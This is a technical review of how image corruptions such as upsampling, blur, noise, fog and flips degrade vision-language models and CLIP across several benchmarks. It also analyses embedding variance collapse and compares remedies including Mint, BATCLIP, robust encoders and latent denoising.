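All nine models lost the most accuracy to upsampling and the second most to elastic distortion. On MMMU-Pro, upsampling, elastic distortion and zoom blur were the three most damaging corruptions for every model at high severity, though their order varied. This is the most stable ranking in the study. It also holds when the drop is measured as a share of visual gain, the accuracy that the images contribute. High-severity upsampling removed 65.6% of the models' visual gain on MMBench, and high-severity zoom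 blur removed 77.6% on MMMU-Pro.

The upsampling result is puzzling because enlarging a picture by interpolation removes no detail, and a model that scales every picture to a fixed size would shrink it back again. Saxena and colleagues suggest that interpolation disturbs the fine patterns within the small patches that image encoders read. A simpler explanation would be that their software also crops the enlarged picture back to its original size, in which case a sixfold enlargement would leave only 1/36 of the scene. The published settings list only the scale factors, so they don't show whether the software crops. Until someone tests the two explanations separately, the result is weak evidence that enlarged photographs are hard for these models in general.

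Two alterations that remove no information were also among the most harmful. Flipping the picture upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points on average, and inverting its colors lowered them by 10.1. Saxena and colleagues found only three high-severity corruptions that did more harm than the vertical flip. Mirroring the picture from left to right lowered scores by 6.9 points.

Part of these losses may come from the scoring. The benchmark keeps the original answers, so a model that correctly reports that the dog is now on the left is marked wrong. Color inversion creates the same problem for questions about color. Inversion lowers scores much less on MMMU-Pro, by 1.4 points, which is consistent with this explanation, although the models also rely less on the images there.

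Among the least damaging corruptions, strong JPEG compression lowered accuracy by well under a point in the Qwen and InternVL families. Converting the picture to gray lowered accuracy by 3.2 points on average, and automatic contrast adjustment did not lower it. Low and mid levels of darkening and weak Gaussian noise raised the average by 0.1 or 0.2 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

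### Differences between model families

The same two corruptions did the most damage in all four model families, but the ranking of the rest varied. At high severity, shot noise, the grain that appears when a camera catches too little light, lowered Gemma's accuracy by 12.9 points and Qwen's by 5.1. It was the fourth most damaging alteration for Gemma but not among the top five for any Qwen or Molmo model. Pixelation lowered InternVL's accuracy by more than twice as much as Qwen's. With 869 questions per model, these gaps are too large for sampling error to explain.

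Model size doesn't explain the differences. Within InternVL3.5, the 8-billion-parameter model lost more to elastic distortion (28.8 points) than the 4-billion (25.3) or 14-billion (24.7) model. The families differ in their image encoders, their training data and how they split large images, and the study can't separate the effects of these factors.

Comparisons with a reference model can hide such differences. Saxena and colleagues write that relative robustness is best under noise, because the nine models' error there averages 76.9% of the reference model's. But the reference model, Gemma, is unusually sensitive to shot noise, so the figure partly reflects Gemma's weakness and doesn't show that noise is a mild corruption.

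### Nine groups of corruption in MLLM-IC

*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* introduced MLLM-IC, which covers 40 corruption types and 34 capabilities. The paper's supplement gives results for 11 models on a smaller version of MLLM-IC with 50 questions per capability. The table shows the percentage accuracy of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on nine groups of corruption. All three models are well behind the best models of December 2026.

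| Group | Mean of 11 models | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 65.0 | 70.5 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Blur | 55.1 | 53.6 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Compression | 56.2 | 58.6 | 67.4 | 65.7 |
| Texture change | 56.7 | 61.3 | 69.0 | 66.8 |
| Noise | 58.0 | 63.9 | 71.1 | 66.9 |
| Shape change | 59.3 | 60.7 | 71.6 | 71.9 |
| Occlusion | 61.5 | 63.0 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| Weather | 61.9 | 66.8 | 75.6 | 75.2 |
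| Color change | 63.2 | 68.4 | 77.4 | 77.1 |
| Geometric change | 63.9 | 69.6 | 78.7 | 77.2 |

Blur reduced accuracy the most for seven of the eleven models, and compression or texture change did so for the other four. GPT-4o lost 16.9 points to blur, more than any other model, but only 6.6 to noise. Qwen2.5-VL lost nearly as much to noise (11.8 points) as to blur (13.4). MiniGPT-4, an early open model, scored 27.7% on clean images and 28.3% on corrupted ones, so its results are little help in judging which corruptions are harmful.

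The table appears to contradict Saxena and colleagues, who found geometric distortion devastating and compression harmless. The results for geometry differ mostly because the two studies label distortions differently. MLLM-IC uses "geometric" only for operations that move the whole picture in one consistent way, such as a rotation. It puts distortions that warp separate regions under "shape change", which lowered scores by 5.7 points on average. The results for compression probably differ because Saxena and colleagues tested weaker compression, stopping at JPEG quality 20, which still leaves a fairly clear picture.

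*Revisiting Visual Corruptions in LVLMs* (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides failures under corruption into fewer groups, those caused by shape and those caused by texture.

### The 2022 study of image-text models

An earlier study had already put zoom blur at the top. Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift*, examined 12 models on five tasks. They applied 17 alterations to the images at five levels each: the usual ones from ImageNet-C, plus a restyling of the photograph that changes its textures. Their impact score, MMI, is the drop as a share of the clean score:

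$$\mathrm{MMI}=\frac{s_c-s_p}{s_c}$$

Here $s_c$ is the score on clean images and $s_p$ the score on altered ones, so MMI is one minus the share retained.

One task was retrieval, in which a model finds the caption for a given photograph or the photograph for a given caption. The score is the sum of how often the right match is among the model's first one, first five and first ten choices. The table gives impact scores calculated from the published results on Flickr30K, a set of captioned photographs, and averaged over the five levels. TCL and ALBEF are contrastive models with an added component that compares image and text in detail, and both had extra training for retrieval, which CLIP did not.

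| Alteration | CLIP | TCL | ALBEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom blur | 14.2% | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Pixelation | 12.0% | 35.1% | 24.5% |
| Restyling | 16.1% | 21.7% | 19.7% |
| Motion blur | 4.5% | 10.4% | 10.7% |
| Contrast loss | 3.4% | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| Fog | 2.6% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Glass blur | 0.7% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Brightness | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

Qiu, Zhu and colleagues conclude that zoom blur consistently has the greatest impact, which is usually but not always true. It did the most harm to all three models on COCO, and also in captioning and in two tasks that involve judging whether a statement fits the images. On Flickr30K, however, restyling harmed CLIP more and pixelation harmed TCL more.

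The paper's findings on which model is most robust are less reliable. It reports the lowest impact score for BLIP, a model that also generates text. But under image alterations on Flickr30K, BLIP lost 9.2% on average, while CLIP without extra training lost 6.5%.

### Fog, rain, contrast loss and motion blur compared

Fog is a middling to mild corruption in most of these tests, all of which use flat, simulated fog. ViT-L/14 keeps about two-thirds of its clean accuracy in level 5 fog, and the three retrieval models lose about 3% on average over the five levels. In *Analysing the Robustness of Vision-Language-Models to Common Corruptions*, Usama, Asim and colleagues (2025) tested LLaVA-1.5 on questions that require reading text in a picture and found fog the least harmful of the natural weather effects. Saxena and colleagues give no separate figure for fog, but it is not among the five worst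 alterations for any model at any severity. At high severity on MMBench, it can therefore have lowered scores by at most about 6 points for the most robust model and 13 for the least robust.

There is much less evidence on rain, because ImageNet-C leaves it out. Saxena and colleagues do include it, and the same upper limits apply as for fog, because rain is also absent from the lists of the five worst alterations. Spatter is the closest substitute in the ImageNet-C code. Usama and colleagues found that raising spatter from level 1 to level 5 lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by about 3 points on questions about objects and by more on questions about text. In MLLM-IC, weather corruptions as a group lowered scores by 3.1 points. Rain streaks therefore seem fairly mild for questions about ordinary photographs, but driving scenes add wet roads and reflections.

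Contrast loss usually does more harm than fog. The gap is largest on ImageNet-C for ViT-B/16, which is about twice as accurate in fog as under contrast loss. The gap is smaller for ViT-L/14. In retrieval it is only a point or two, and fog does more harm to TCL. The ImageNet-C settings contribute to this order, because level 5 contrast loss removes more of the scene's contrast than level 5 fog does. Among generative models, contrast loss also harmed the captions in *Robust-LLaVA* about twice as much as fog did. But the strongest contrast loss that Saxena and colleagues used, probably equal to ImageNet-C's level 4, was not among the five most damaging corruptions for any model. This may be because answering questions with a few written options requires less information from the picture than choosing among 1,000 classes.

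Motion blur lowers ViT-L/14's accuracy by 32 points, the smallest loss among the four ImageNet-C blurs. Usama and colleagues found that at level 5 it reduced LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 57.5% to about 52% on text questions and from 62.5% to about 53% on object questions. Xing and colleagues measured a smaller loss of 3.9 points for the same model on text. The InternVL3.5 family lost 7.3 points on MMBench, although the strongest blur in that test was only about as strong as ImageNet-C's first or second level. Motion blur can therefore substantially reduce generative models' accuracy even at moderate strength, whereas fog and rain have not yet caused a loss that large in any test that reports them separately on ordinary multiple-choice perception questions.

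### Testing the idea of a general ranking

A general ranking would have to survive a change in the strength of the corruptions, and the results for noise don't. Saxena and colleagues set the spread of their Gaussian noise to 0.02, 0.06 and 0.10 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. They set shot noise by a scale $c$ of 25, 10 and 5. If $c$ has its usual meaning, a pixel of brightness $x$ receives noise with a spread of

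$$\sqrt{x/c}$$

For a mid-gray pixel, the standard deviation of the shot noise is 0.14 at low severity and 0.32 at high severity, so even the weakest shot noise tested is stronger than the strongest Gaussian noise. This probably explains why shot noise is among the five worst alterations for several models on MMBench, while Gaussian noise is not among the five worst for any model.

At level 5, the ImageNet-C code uses Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.38 and a JPEG quality of 7, both much harsher than the strongest settings Saxena and colleagues used. When Usama and colleagues applied ImageNet-C corruptions to LLaVA-1.5, Gaussian noise reduced its accuracy on object questions from 62.5% to below 50%, a larger drop than motion blur or frost caused. Generative models therefore appear to tolerate noise partly because some tests use mild settings.

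Image size also changes the ranking. Glass blur is the worst corruption for CLIP on ImageNet-C but ties for the mildest in CLIP's retrieval results. It moves pixels by a few positions, which matters in an image 224 pixels wide, but much of the damage to a larger photograph disappears when the software shrinks the photograph for the model. Pixelation goes from second mildest on ImageNet-C to one of the worst in retrieval, which image size doesn't obviously explain. Matching a whole sentence may require more detail than naming one object, or the two studies may have pixelated their images differently. Li, Wang and colleagues' *Res-Bench* tests resolution itself, with 14,400 samples across 12 resolutions.

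The clearest evidence that the task matters comes from Usama and colleagues, because they used one model and one set of corruptions. They asked LLaVA-1.5 5,000 questions about text in pictures and 12,578 about objects and their relations. These are its approximate accuracies under level 5 blur:

| Corruption | Text questions | Object questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 57.5% | 62.5% |
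| Glass blur | 56% | Just below 50% |
| Motion blur | 51–52% | 53% |
| Zoom blur | 45% | Just above 51% |

Glass blur was the mildest blur for text and the worst for objects. The text result is surprising because glass blur scrambles pixels, which should make words hard to read. LLaVA-1.5's standard prompt for this question set includes words that separate software has read from the image. If the researchers used that prompt with words taken from the clean images, the model could have answered many questions without reading the corrupted text. The text results would then understate the damage from every corruption, though zoom blur would still stand out.

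The paper's summary also lists frost and impulse noise as the most harmful corruptions for object questions, but its figures show that LLaVA-1.5 scored about 53% under level 5 frost, higher than under glass blur or Gaussian noise. This may be because the researchers sometimes describe only the decline from level 1 to level 5.

The damage from zoom blur also depends on the task. Zoom blur averages copies of the picture at different magnifications, so the center stays fairly sharp while the edges smear. A classifier may still be able to name a single object in the middle, and zoom blur is only the eighth most damaging of fifteen corruptions for ViT-L/14 on ImageNet-C. Captions and questions about relations draw on the whole scene, and for these tasks zoom blur is the most damaging corruption or close to it. Blur in general also affects some abilities more than others. In MLLM-IC, increasing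 blur from level 1 to level 5 reduced DeepSeek-VL's performance by 25% at recognizing objects and their parts, and by 17% at judging spatial relationships.

The choice of test questions affects how much the measured damage differs between corruptions. Sui and colleagues argue that existing tests consist largely of questions that barely distinguish between models. Questions that every model answers correctly in any weather also can't show whether fog does more damage than rain, so a test full of them makes all corruptions look more alike.

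### Which orderings recur

Blur did more harm than weather, on average, in all three CLIP columns from *Mint* and for all eleven models in MLLM-IC, although the difference for one weak model was only 0.1 points. Blur also did slightly more harm to CLIP's retrieval on Flickr30K, but weather did slightly more on COCO. These are averages over each group, and individual corruptions can differ from them. Snow, for example, harmed CLIP's retrieval more than motion blur did.

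Brightness changes consistently do little damage. They are the least harmful corruption in every CLIP column, tie for least harmful in CLIP's retrieval results, and barely affected LLaVA-1.5 on either kind of question. Solarization and inversion, which also change an image's colors, are among the most harmful corruptions for generative models.

Contrast loss does more damage than fog to CLIP on all three test sets and to every retrieval model except TCL. Zoom blur and elastic distortion are among the most damaging corruptions for all four families of generative models that Saxena and colleagues tested, and zoom blur was also the most damaging in the 2022 study.

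Other orderings change from test to test. Glass blur and pixelation can each be among the worst corruptions or among the mildest. Noise ranks as the most damaging for CLIP, fourth of nine groups in MLLM-IC, and anywhere from fourth to outside the top five for the families in the table above. Fog is clearly easier than motion blur for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-C, but slightly harder on CIFAR-100-C, where the same encoder scored 41.7% in fog and 43.1% under motion blur. Someone choosing a model for foggy photographs therefore needs fog results from a similar task and image size.

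## Why recognition fails and how much of it can be recovered

When a classifier misclassifies a corrupted photograph, either the image no longer contains enough information to identify the object, or the information is still there and the model fails to use it. Changing the model helps only in the second case.

A classifier's accuracy, like a person's, gives a lower limit on how many images are still recognizable. At ImageNet-C's highest severity level, CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder gets 24.5% of images right and the larger ViT-L/14 gets 39.6%. With Mint, the correction method that Bao and colleagues propose, ViT-L/14 gets 47.0%. At least 47% of the images are therefore still recognizable, and ViT-B/16 fails on nearly half of those. It would get a few of them wrong even without corruption, because its clean accuracy is about five points lower than ViT-L/14's. Of the other 53%, some may be illegible,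 ViT-L/14 would misclassify some even when clean, and a better model might recognize the rest.

### Embedding variance collapse

Bao and colleagues studied why CLIP fails on corrupted images and found that corruption makes its image embeddings more alike, whether or not the images belong to the same class. They called this variance collapse.

Two quantities describe it. Let $z_i$ be the embedding of image $i$, scaled to length 1. Let $\bar z$ be the mean embedding of all images, and $\bar z_c$ the mean embedding of the $N_c$ images in class $c$. With $C$ classes,

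$$V_{\text{between}}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\lVert\bar z_c-\bar z\rVert^2,\qquad V_{\text{within}}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i\in c}\lVert z_i-\bar z_c\rVert^2$$

Between-class variance measures how far apart the classes are, and within-class variance measures how scattered the images of each class are. Classification is easiest when between-class variance is large and within-class variance is small.

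Bao and colleagues computed between-class and within-class variance on CIFAR-100-C under 76 conditions, made up of the clean images and fifteen corruptions at five severity levels each. Both variances fell as severity rose, under every corruption. Across the 76 conditions, the correlation with accuracy was 0.98 for between-class variance and 0.86 for within-class variance.

### Deriving the collapse

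The paper explains the collapse with a simplified model of an embedding for two equally common classes. Before scaling, the embedding of each image has four parts:

- The class part is $\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other.
- The irrelevant part, such as the background, has $d_{\text{irr}}$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$ at random.
- The shift part is $s\delta$, which is the same for every image. It represents the features that all foggy pictures have in common, for example.
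- The noise part has $d_{\text{noise}}$ entries, each $+s$ or $-s$ at random.

Here $s$ is the strength of the corruption, which need not match the numbered severity levels. The squared length of the whole list is the same for every image:

$$Z^2=\lVert\mu\rVert^2+d_{\text{irr}}+s^2\left(\lVert\delta\rVert^2+d_{\text{noise}}\right)$$

The encoder then divides the list by $Z$ to give it length 1. Averaged over all images, the class part cancels out, as do the irrelevant and noise parts, so only $s\delta/Z$ is left. Averaged over one class, the class part remains as well. The class mean therefore differs from the overall mean by $\mu/Z$ in one direction or the other, and squaring this gives

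$$V_{\text{between}}=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2+d_{\text{irr}}+s^2(\lVert\delta\rVert^2+d_{\text{noise}})}$$

Within a class, only the irrelevant and noise parts vary, so

$$V_{\text{within}}=\frac{d_{\text{irr}}+s^2d_{\text{noise}}}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2+d_{\text{irr}}+s^2(\lVert\delta\rVert^2+d_{\text{noise}})}$$

Suppose $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ and $d_{\text{irr}}$ are both 8, $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ is 3 and $d_{\text{noise}}$ is 1. The squared length is then $16+4s^2$, and it divides up like this:

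| Strength $s$ | Between-class variance | Within-class variance | Shift common to all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.65 |

As the corruption part of the image embedding grows, the class part does not shrink until the embedding is scaled to a fixed length, which leaves less of that length for the class part.

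Between-class variance always falls in this model, but within-class variance falls only if the shift is large enough compared with the noise ($\lVert\delta\rVert^2 > 1$ in the example). Bao and colleagues saw within-class variance fall under every corruption, including random noise, so CLIP probably encodes even noise partly as a shared feature, roughly "this picture is grainy". Other work also suggests that encoders record how an image was made. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Ramos and others in which traces of the camera and of image processing were strong enough to override the picture's subject in a model's predictions.

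### Whether the collapse causes the errors

This kind of collapse can leave every prediction unchanged. If the text embeddings of the two classes differ only along $\mu$, the correct class scores higher at every strength. In the example, accuracy would stay at 100% while between-class variance fell to 0.07, and the classifier would only become less confident.

Errors appear if the corruption also pushes images toward one of the text embeddings. Suppose the difference between the text embeddings is $\mu+0.6\delta$. Apart from a positive factor, the first class then leads the second by

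$$\pm\lVert\mu\rVert^2+0.6\,s\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2=\pm8+1.8s$$

with a plus for images of the first class and a minus for images of the second. At $s=4$ the second class's images score $-0.8$, which is still correct. At $s=5$ they score $+1$, so the classifier assigns every image to the first class, and accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. Between-class variance falls only from 0.10 to 0.07 over the same step. Real images vary more than this, so their accuracy would fall gradually, but the example shows how variance and accuracy can fall together without the variance being the cause.

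The correlation for within-class variance is a further reason for caution. Accuracy was lower where the classes were more compact, although compact classes should be easier to classify. Rising severity lowers all three quantities, which would by itself produce strong correlations among them.

### Mint

Changing the embeddings and measuring accuracy again is a better test than correlating the two. Mint does this while the model is in use, without correct labels. It adjusts the image encoder's LayerNorm weights, which control how strongly each feature counts, in these steps:

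1. CLIP encodes a batch of images, 20 by default, and guesses a class for each.
2. The program updates two kinds of running average: the mean embedding of all images so far, and the mean embedding of the images assigned to each class.
3. It uses these averages to estimate the between-class variance, with the guesses in place of true labels.
4. It works out which changes to the LayerNorm weights would raise this variance, averages the result with those from earlier batches, and changes the weights by one step.
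5. The adjusted encoder produces new embeddings for the batch. The program also moves each class's text embedding toward the mean image embedding for that class, slightly at first and more as the number of images grows.
6. CLIP gives its final answers. The encoder's weights then return to their original values, but the running averages carry over to the next batch.

Bao and colleagues prove that in their simplified model this update always reduces the weight of the shift, and that it increases the weight of the class part if the guesses depend more on that part than on background or noise. In the example above, removing the shift altogether at $s=5$ would raise the between-class variance from 0.07 to 0.20 and remove the bias toward the first class.

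| Encoder and test set | Clean | CLIP, level 5 | With Mint, level 5 | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, CIFAR-10-C | 88.3% | 59.0% | 71.0% | 41% |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100-C | 68.4% | 35.8% | 44.1% | 25% |
| ViT-L/14, ImageNet-C | 73.0% | 39.6% | 47.0% | 22% |

The last column may be somewhat too high, because Mint also does well on clean images, so part of its gain may be a general improvement. Mint processes 10,000 CIFAR-100-C images in 67 seconds, compared with 21 seconds for CLIP alone and about 50 minutes for WATT-S, the most accurate rival method, which reached 41.9%. Even when images arrive one at a time, Mint scores 43.1% on CIFAR-100-C and 45.8% on ImageNet-C.

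On ImageNet-C, the share recovered depends heavily on the corruption:

| Corruption | CLIP | With Mint | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 42.2% | 54.6% | 40% |
| Contrast loss | 35.1% | 48.9% | 36% |
| Fog | 49.7% | ≈57% | ≈32% |
| Elastic distortion | 30.3% | 43.9% | 32% |
| Glass blur | 25.3% | 37.2% | 25% |
| Motion blur | 41.0% | 46.6% | 18% |
| Defocus blur | 34.6% | 39.6% | 13% |
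| Gaussian noise | 27.4% | 33.0% | 12% |

Contrast loss leaves every edge in place, so we would expect a large gain there if much of the failure lies in the model. The pattern is weaker on CIFAR-10-C, where Mint recovers about half of the lost accuracy under both contrast loss and motion blur, and 45% under Gaussian noise.

VTE combines CLIP's embeddings of several altered copies of each image without changing the model. In Bao and colleagues' tests, it raised ViT-B/16's accuracy under contrast loss on CIFAR-100-C from 34.5% to 49.9%, more than Mint did. When Maharana and colleagues tested a method of the same name with the same encoder and test set, accuracy fell from 34.6% to 30.0%. The 20-point difference between the two results can't be due to chance. One version may have included copies with stretched contrast, which would undo much of the corruption. If so, simple image processing can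 recover about as much accuracy as adapting the model.

Mint raised both accuracy and the true between-class variance, which supports the link between them. But it also suppresses the features common to corrupted images and moves the text embeddings, so the gain can't be attributed to variance alone.

### BATCLIP

BATCLIP, a method by Maharana and colleagues, adjusts the LayerNorm weights of both the image encoder and the text encoder, about 0.044% of CLIP's parameters. Like Mint, it starts with CLIP's predictions and averages the image embeddings assigned to each class. It then updates the weights in one step to make the predictions more confident, bring each class average closer to that class's text embedding, and push the class averages apart. It restores the original weights only when the type of corruption changes.

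At level 5, BATCLIP raised ViT-B/16's accuracy from 61.2% to 73.9% on CIFAR-10-C, from 35.8% to 42.1% on CIFAR-100-C and from 24.5% to 30.7% on ImageNet-C. The ImageNet-C gains were 8.9 points under contrast loss, 6.4 under motion blur and 5.1 in fog. With ViT-L/14, average accuracy rose less, from 39.6% to 42.8%, and Mint did better with that encoder.

Testing each aim separately gives these average accuracies for ViT-B/16:

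| What the method optimizes | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (CLIP unchanged) | 61.2% | 35.8% | 24.5% |
| Confidence only | 60.7% | 38.2% | 24.0% |
| Match with text only | 61.2% | 36.6% | 22.8% |
| Separation of classes only | 73.2% | 41.4% | 30.1% |
| All three | 73.9% | 42.1% | 30.7% |

Separating the classes is enough to provide about nine-tenths of the gain. Maharana and colleagues attribute BATCLIP's advantage on the larger encoder to matching image features with the text, but on ViT-B/16 matching alone helped little and slightly lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C.

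The ImageNet-C result is surprising because each batch contains only 64 images, drawn from 1,000 classes. CLIP assigns only one image in the batch to most of the classes it uses, so pushing the class averages apart mostly pushes individual images apart. This raises the total variance, which in the four-part model equals 1 minus the common shift's share. Much of BATCLIP's gain may therefore come from removing what all the corrupted images have in common.

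Adaptation can also lower accuracy. TENT, an older method that only increases a model's confidence in its predictions, cut ViT-B/16's accuracy under Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10-C from 37.9% to 15.5%. If most of the predictions are wrong, increasing confidence in them reinforces the errors. Methods that learn from a model's own predictions are therefore least reliable where its accuracy is lowest.

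### Lost frequencies

An older line of research describes corruptions by the spatial frequencies they damage in the picture, whereas embedding variance describes their effect inside CLIP. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies make up the broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies make up edges and fine texture. Yin and colleagues argued in 2019 that training against adversarial attacks or with added noise helps a network handle corruptions that mainly affect high frequencies, but can make it worse at handling low-frequency ones such as fog and contrast loss.

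Motion blur weakens high frequencies along the direction of the blur. The original ImageNet-C code smears each pixel to one side only, unlike the symmetric version in yamle. Stripes that repeat every 20 pixels along that direction keep about 84% of their strength at level 1 and 17% at level 5. If their brightness originally varied by 40 steps, it still varies by about seven at level 5, so rounding to whole numbers does not erase them. Contrast loss at level 5 keeps only 5% of the strength of every frequency, so the same stripes vary by two steps. This difference is consistent with ViT-L/14's lower accuracy under contrast loss than under motion blur, but it doesn't explain why Mint recovers twice as large a share of the lost accuracy under contrast loss. Mint may recover more there because contrast loss weakens all frequencies equally, while motion blur weakens some more than others.

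*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* cites a comparison of 84 CLIP models in which the encoder's architecture strongly affected sensitivity to blur. The paper also suggests models that split a large image into tiles at several scales may cope better with blur than encoders with a fixed input size. This is a hypothesis, because such models also differ in size and numerical precision.

### Shape, texture and image patches

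A dog has a characteristic outline and fur, and a corruption can damage either. In their 2026 paper on shape and texture, Qiu and colleagues argue that the two kinds of damage lead to different mistakes. A model might confuse the dog with an animal that has similar fur or one that has a similar outline.

Their method, ST-CD, uses this idea to correct answers without any training. It shows the model the corrupted picture and two altered copies: an edge drawing, which keeps mainly shape, and a jigsaw of shuffled pieces, which keeps mainly texture. The model's answers for the copies show what it would predict from shape or texture alone. ST-CD uses these answers to correct the scores for the corrupted picture, giving more weight to whichever copy appears more informative.

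Qiu and colleagues tested LLaVA on pictures with two corruptions at once, such as noise and blur. Average accuracy rose from 45.5% to 57.3% on these pictures, from 81.7% to 95.3% when part of the picture was hidden, and from 62.7% to 75.5% under compression. These gains suggest that many of the pictures LLaVA originally got wrong still contained enough information to be classified correctly.

These results are weaker evidence for separating shape from texture. VCD, a simpler method that compares the picture with a noisy copy of itself, reached 54.3% on the double corruptions, achieving three-quarters of ST-CD's gain. Most of the benefit therefore comes from comparing the model's answers for the original and a damaged copy, and only a few points come from separating shape and texture. Because ST-CD uses an extra copy, it takes about 0.56 seconds per image, compared with 0.37 for VCD.

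*Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan et al., 2025) tested more directly whether models depend on shape or texture, using clean photographs. LLaVA-1.5 named the object in 68.1% of the original photographs, in 66.5% after their pieces were shuffled, and in 53.2% when only edges were left. The paper concludes that such models rely more on texture than on shape. But the edge drawings also lack color and background and look unlike photographs, so the loss of texture probably accounts for only part of the difference.

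*SDCD* (2026) similarly describes image encoders as treating an image like a bag of patches, giving more weight to local texture than to overall structure. However, *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that vision-language models often rely more on shape than their image encoders do, so a weakness in the encoder doesn't always carry over fully to the model's answers.

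Recognition may also fail because corruption disturbs the image patches. ViT-B/16 divides a standard image into 196 square patches, and a corruption that changes the fine pattern inside each one alters the encoder's input at its first step. Saxena and colleagues proposed this explanation for the large losses on enlarged pictures. The shuffling result is compatible with it, since the content of the patches seems to matter more than their arrangement, but neither study isolates the effect of disturbed patches.

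The background also affects accuracy. Chandhok and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of LLaVA-NEXT's image encoder. It was right for 77.5% of the original photographs and 88.3% when a black background replaced the real one. When the object was only a silhouette, accuracy was 63.7% with the real background and 47.9% with a white one. The surroundings thus make a clear object harder to recognize but help when the object is obscured. Real haze may therefore do less harm than ImageNet-C's flat fog, which obscures the subject and background equally.

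### Where the information is lost inside the model

In a generative vision-language model, the image passes through an encoder, then a projector that converts the encoder's output for the language model, then the language model. Chandhok and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the output of each stage. If a probe can identify the object, the information needed to recognize it is still present at that stage. Probes trained on shuffled labels performed poorly, so the original probes were not just memorizing the examples.

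The table gives accuracy on photographs from the Pascal VOC collection, first clean and then averaged over several kinds of noise, blur and snow:

| Model | Encoder | Projector | Language model | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 96.8% → 90.8% | 95.8% → 89.3% | 91.0% → 87.7% | 90.2% → 87.4% |
| LLaVA-NEXT | 97.3% → 89.7% | 96.6% → 88.2% | 94.1% → 87.3% | 94.1% → 87.3% |
| InstructBLIP | 98.0% → 95.3% | 98.6% → 95.9% | 95.0% → 90.5% | 70.0% → 69.5% |
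| BLIP-2 | 98.0% → 95.2% | 99.0% → 95.4% | 57.6% → 57.5% | 38.0% → 38.2% |

In both LLaVA models, the loss from corruption is already visible at the encoder, and the projector adds less than a point to it. Accuracy falls less in the written answers than at the encoder. Chandhok and colleagues suggest that some of the information never reached the answer even on clean images, so corruption could not remove it. This is a simpler explanation than the language model repairing some of the damage. BLIP-2 is an extreme case, with answers that were no worse on corrupted images but were right only 38% of the time on clean ones.

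The encoder probes may overstate how much information the encoder loses. If they were trained only on clean images, they could fail because corruption has moved the embeddings, even though the classes are still separable. Mint's results show that such shifts are partly reversible.

The stages after the encoder can also lose a lot of accuracy, even on uncorrupted images. On clean photographs of dog breeds, a probe on LLaVA-1.5's encoder was right 91.9% of the time, while the model's written answers were right 19.9% of the time. Only 0.17% of the examples used to train the model to answer questions were about dog breeds. Repairing the encoder's output for a foggy photograph of a dog might therefore not be enough for the model to name the breed correctly.

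### Encoders trained against attacks

A more drastic remedy is to replace the encoder. *Robust-LLaVA* uses encoders trained on web-scale collections of images, with each image altered slightly to cause as much error as possible. The researchers then train LLaVA's language model to work with the new encoder.

This protects the model against attacks. When an attacker could change each pixel by up to 4 of 255 brightness steps, LLaVA's caption score on COCO was 3.6 with the usual CLIP encoder and 76.6 with the largest robust one. But on clean images, the robust encoder lowered the caption score from 126.5 to 110.4 and accuracy on the text-reading test TextVQA from 44.1% to 24.3%.

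An attack-trained encoder is also a poor choice for fog and low contrast. As fog and contrast loss increased, LLaVA's captions got worse much faster with this kind of encoder than with CLIP. Yin and colleagues had found a similar pattern in earlier networks. This may be because training against tiny changes teaches the encoder to ignore faint patterns. Level 5 contrast loss shrinks a difference of 80 brightness steps to 4, which is about the size of change the encoder has learned to ignore.

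### Training a model to repair its own features

*Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* keeps the encoder and changes how the language model learns to use its output. During training, the method adds random noise to about 10% of the image features that reach the language model, mostly from the important parts of the picture, and blanks out about 2%, mostly from elsewhere. A small decoder attached halfway through the language model is trained to reconstruct the encoder's original features at the damaged positions. The decoder is not used after training, so the finished model runs as fast as before.

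The training never uses foggy or blurred pictures, so accuracy on them tests whether the repair carries over to real image damage. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-VL at severity level 5, in percent, without and with the method:

| Test | Clean | Blur | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 83.1 → 84.5 | 60.2 → 62.5 | 69.1 → 71.1 |
| GQA (objects and relations) | 60.2 → 64.6 | 51.1 → 57.9 | 54.7 → 62.3 |
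| TextVQA (reading text) | 81.8 → 83.7 | 33.9 → 35.9 | 70.9 → 73.0 |
| OCRBench (reading text) | 82.3 → 84.2 | 19.9 → 22.3 | 68.6 → 71.8 |

Every score improves, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. Across 18 tests on clean images, the only declines were small drops for two of the three models on MME, a set of yes-or-no questions, and a 0.3-point drop for one model on a science test.

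Much of the gain under corruption is general improvement, because scores on clean images rise too. Robustness does improve on GQA, where the gap between scores on clean and weather-corrupted images shrinks from 5.5 points to 2.3. On MMBench, that gap shrinks only from 14.0 to 13.4. Under blur, the gap stays at about 48 points on TextVQA and about 62 on OCRBench.

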